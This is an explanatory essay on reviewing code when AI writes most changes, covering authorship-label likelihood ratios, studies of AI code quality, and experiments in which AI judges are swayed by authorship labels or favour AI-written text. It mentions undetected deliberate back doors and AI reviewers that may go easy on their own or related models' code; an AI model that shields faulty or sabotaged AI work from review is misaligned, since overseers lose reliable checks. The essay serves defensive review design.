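Suppose a company reviews 10,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful. AI wrote 95% of the harmful changes and 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Harmful share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Written by AI | 95 | 8,910 | 9,005 | 1.05% |
| Written by people | 5 | 990 | 995 | 0.50% |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1.00% |

If AI wrote 95% of harmful changes and 90% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or 1.06. A reviewer who learns that AI wrote a change should raise their estimate of the chance of harm from 1% to 1.05%. Reading only the AI-written changes would save a tenth of the work and miss 5% of the harmful changes. The ratio could not exceed 1.11 even if AI had written every harmful change. If AI wrote all the code, every change would be flagged as AI-written and the ratio would be exactly 1, as it was for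 curl's bug reports by October 2026.

In the table, an AI-written change is about twice as likely to be harmful as a human-written one. That matters to a manager deciding whether to use AI or how much testing to pay for, but it hardly helps a reviewer decide which change to read first when most of them are AI-written. If AI wrote only a tenth of the code, the same difference in risk would make an AI-written change about 1.9 times as likely to be harmful as the average change.

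"Harmful" here covers both honest mistakes and sabotage. The studies below count reverted changes, defects and security flaws, but none of them establishes what anyone intended.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share with the company's "created-by-ai" label rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

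The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, using colleagues' output in the same months as a baseline. They estimated that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at the same time, in early 2026, so they could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% by the end, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments, and the share of all pull requests with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

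Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts (new pull requests that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. If the AI-written changes had suddenly become much worse, reverts should have become more common, so this is some evidence that they had not. But the study measured how many pull requests were reverts, not how many AI-written changes were later reverted. After June 2025, pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This is probably because developers seldom need AI to undo a change, and it doesn't show how well AI-written changes last.

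A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Reverts therefore miss security holes that nobody has found and code that works but is hard to maintain. They would also miss a deliberate back door, since a product with a good back door still works. People are also less likely to notice problems when fewer of them read the code.

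Growing output also makes the share of reverts look lower. If reverts come a month after the changes they undo, and output grows by about 9% a month (roughly this company's average), the share looks about 8% lower than it would if output were steady.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written work soon after merging it. In the one or two weeks after a merge, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower damage. They also warn that the changes labeled as AI-written may have been mainly safer ones.

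### Studies that find AI code worse

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found less reassuring results in records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. At the company that doubled its output, AI-labelled pull requests also spent about 20% longer in review and drew about 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The 718 firms are a better guide to the typical workplace than one company with unlimited AI budgets. More revisions could mean the code was worse, or that reviewers had become stricter because they expected worse code.

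*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people and by three AI models. The human code was more complex and had more problems that make software hard to maintain. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused elements and leftover debugging code. It also had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, which made it worse for a reviewer worried about attackers.

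Direct comparisons of AI and human code are fairly rare. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security tests of AI code usually include no matching human code, so they show that AI writes vulnerable code but not that people write less of it. On maintenance, He and colleagues cite studies in which AI code was more complex or needed rewriting more often, and one controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending AI-assisted code.

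The models that Cotroneo and colleagues tested are also old by now. But even if AI code is still twice as likely as human code to contain a serious vulnerability, a reviewer working where AI writes 90% of the code is in the position shown in the table, with a ratio of about 1.06. Searching every change for the faults themselves would be more useful, since faults such as leftover debugging code are visible whoever wrote them.

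### What an authorship label does to a reviewer

An AI label can change how someone reviews code even when it carries almost no information. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 of 32 participants looked for different things when code was labeled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logic errors and looked more at code quality, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic.

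AI models now do much of the reviewing, and labels can sway them too. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 political and social topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, once with no author named and nine times with different authors named, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

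Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named. Telling the models that an AI model had written the statement lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. These effects are tiny, and they were partly a response to seeing any author named, since naming "a person" moved each model's agreement in the same direction as naming an AI.

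Naming a particular kind of person had a much larger effect. When statements were attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese author should hold the official Chinese view. The model was rating whether the statement fitted the author rather than whether it was sound.

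In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found a far stronger reaction to the AI label. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

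| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authorship labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' choices by 34.3. The researchers worried that Queneau's fame had caused this, so they repeated the test on the models using only the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and got a similar result. They suspect the models learned a bias against AI writing from the human opinions in their training.

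The design probably explains much of the difference from the first experiment, where the models scored each statement and most scores were close to the maximum. Here they had to choose between two passages they considered about equally good, so a slight bias could determine which one they chose. Literary style also leaves more room for prejudice than most code does, since code can be tested by running it.

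In another experiment, labels that all referred to AI biased ratings in both directions. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate sets of story elements. Each set consisted of 20 ready-made sentences that a model had chosen from a pool of 200, so the judges could not recognise anyone's prose. On a seven-point scale, sets labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9 and sets labelled "another language model" averaged 4.5, whichever model had chosen them. The first label raised ratings and the second lowered them, compared with the same judges' scores without labels.

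A reviewer's reaction to a label should depend on the label's likelihood ratio. On the points scale used earlier, where one point doubles the odds, a ratio of 1.06 is less than a tenth of a point. Swapping the labels on the Queneau passages moved the AI judges by about two points, although their blind choices suggest the right weight was close to zero. An AI code reviewer that reacted as strongly would reject sound changes because of a label that should hardly affect it. If it believed the code was its own, it might instead approve faulty changes.

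### A taste for machine prose

Models can also favour AI text without being told where it came from. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it for 89% of products, 78% of papers and 70% of films. People who saw the same pairs chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time.

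The researchers included people to check whether the AI descriptions were just better. That looks unlikely for products, where people mostly preferred the human version, but only 13 people took part, so their results are rough. Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first. The team showed every pair in both orders so that this habit wouldn't favour either side, but the habit can still hide part of a real preference.

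Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the other results would predict, which could easily be chance. The models mainly preferred the same AI prose. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should bear this in mind. Other experiments he reviews did find that models favoured text from related models, in one case by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

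Code offers a better check on such preferences than advertising does, because tests can show whether code works. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people or by the same models, and compared the verdicts with test results. The judges underestimated how often the human-written code was correct. Even the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the incorrect functions.

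If an AI reviewer preferred AI-written code, the main harm would depend on b, the share of code written by AI. It would be unfair rejection of human work when people write most of the code, but if AI wrote 90% of it, the reviewer would be too lenient towards nine changes in ten.

### What blind review would fix

A company can remove the effect of labels by hiding them, as some journals hide authors' names from referees. The Queneau experiment suggests that this works, since the AI judges chose human and AI passages almost equally often when they saw no labels. In the experiment with story elements, the judges' apparent preference for their own choices also disappeared under blind review, once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that mostly used two neighbouring scores.

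Hiding authorship labels from reviewers makes sense even where AI writes everything. A label on every change could make a reviewer too strict or too lenient with all of them, even though it can't make the reviewer favour one change over another.

Blind review does not remove the style of the text, and the models Laurito tested had seen no labels. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in one style cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. A company could similarly run all code through a program that standardises its layout. It could also remove the comments, but then the reviewer would lose explanations that might expose a mistake.

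A reviewer that doesn't know who or what wrote a change can still be incompetent. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of computer chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 48 of them. At the lower rate it also rejects 19 sound changes, and at the higher rate about 560. The likelihood ratio of a rejection, meaning how many times more likely a faulty change is to be rejected than a sound one, is 48 at the lower rate and 1.6 at the higher. So the choice of reviewer can matter far more than any label describing the author.

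A company can measure the bias in its own AI reviewer. It could take 1,000 old changes whose faults it now knows and submit each one unlabeled, labeled as a person's work and labeled as an AI model's work. It should also submit some of them twice with the same label, because a model's answers can vary even when the input doesn't. If verdicts change more often when the label changes than when it stays the same, the label is influencing the reviewer. Comparing the verdicts with the known faults then shows whether the label makes the reviewer too strict or too lenient.

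### Provenance that still varies

Even when AI writes every change, more detailed facts about provenance can vary between changes, so reviewers can still use them to tell risky changes from safe ones.

The task the agent was given is probably the most useful of these. Suppose someone asks an agent to correct spelling in a help page, and its change also alters the login code. If such a mismatch appeared in 20% of harmful changes and 0.5% of harmless ones (invented rates, with a ratio of 40), checking for it would flag about 70 of the 10,000 changes in the table, 20 of them harmful. A mismatch doesn't prove bad intent, since the spelling mistake may have been in the login code, but it gives the reviewer a specific question to ask.

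If a company knows which system wrote each change, it can also find everything written by a model version that turns out to make a particular security mistake. It can assign each change to a reviewer from a different model family, to avoid any bias toward code from related models. Many companies may lack the records to do this. The usage logs that He and colleagues studied did not show which model a developer had used, and they didn't always match the AI labels on pull requests. Of 113 developers who had never used AI according to the logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-written.

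The account shows who started the work and who can answer questions about it. An account that normally edits documentation and suddenly sends an agent to change the payment system deserves a look, much as a sudden change in a Reddit member's writing did. But the account may be stolen or shared.

Permissions show how much damage a change could do, which affects the threshold for acting more than it affects the probability of harm. Suppose letting a harmful change through to the canteen menu is 20 times as bad as holding a change for a human reviewer. Holding a menu change is then worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1/20, or 5%. If letting a harmful change through to the payment system is 1,000 times as bad as holding one, the threshold is 0.1%. If each change has a 1% chance of harm, a person should check the payment change but not the menu change, even if the same model wrote both.

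All of these facts can lose their value in the same way as the AI label. For example, if every developer uses the same model, knowing which model wrote the code doesn't help a reviewer distinguish one submission from another.

Seeing the account, permissions or model behind a change can bias a reviewer while it reads the code. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment in which the name Claude raised AI judges' scores for blog posts and the name Gemini lowered them. A company can avoid this by having one reviewer judge the code blind and record a verdict before anyone looks at those details. A separate check can then compare the change with the task and decide whether a person needs to see it.
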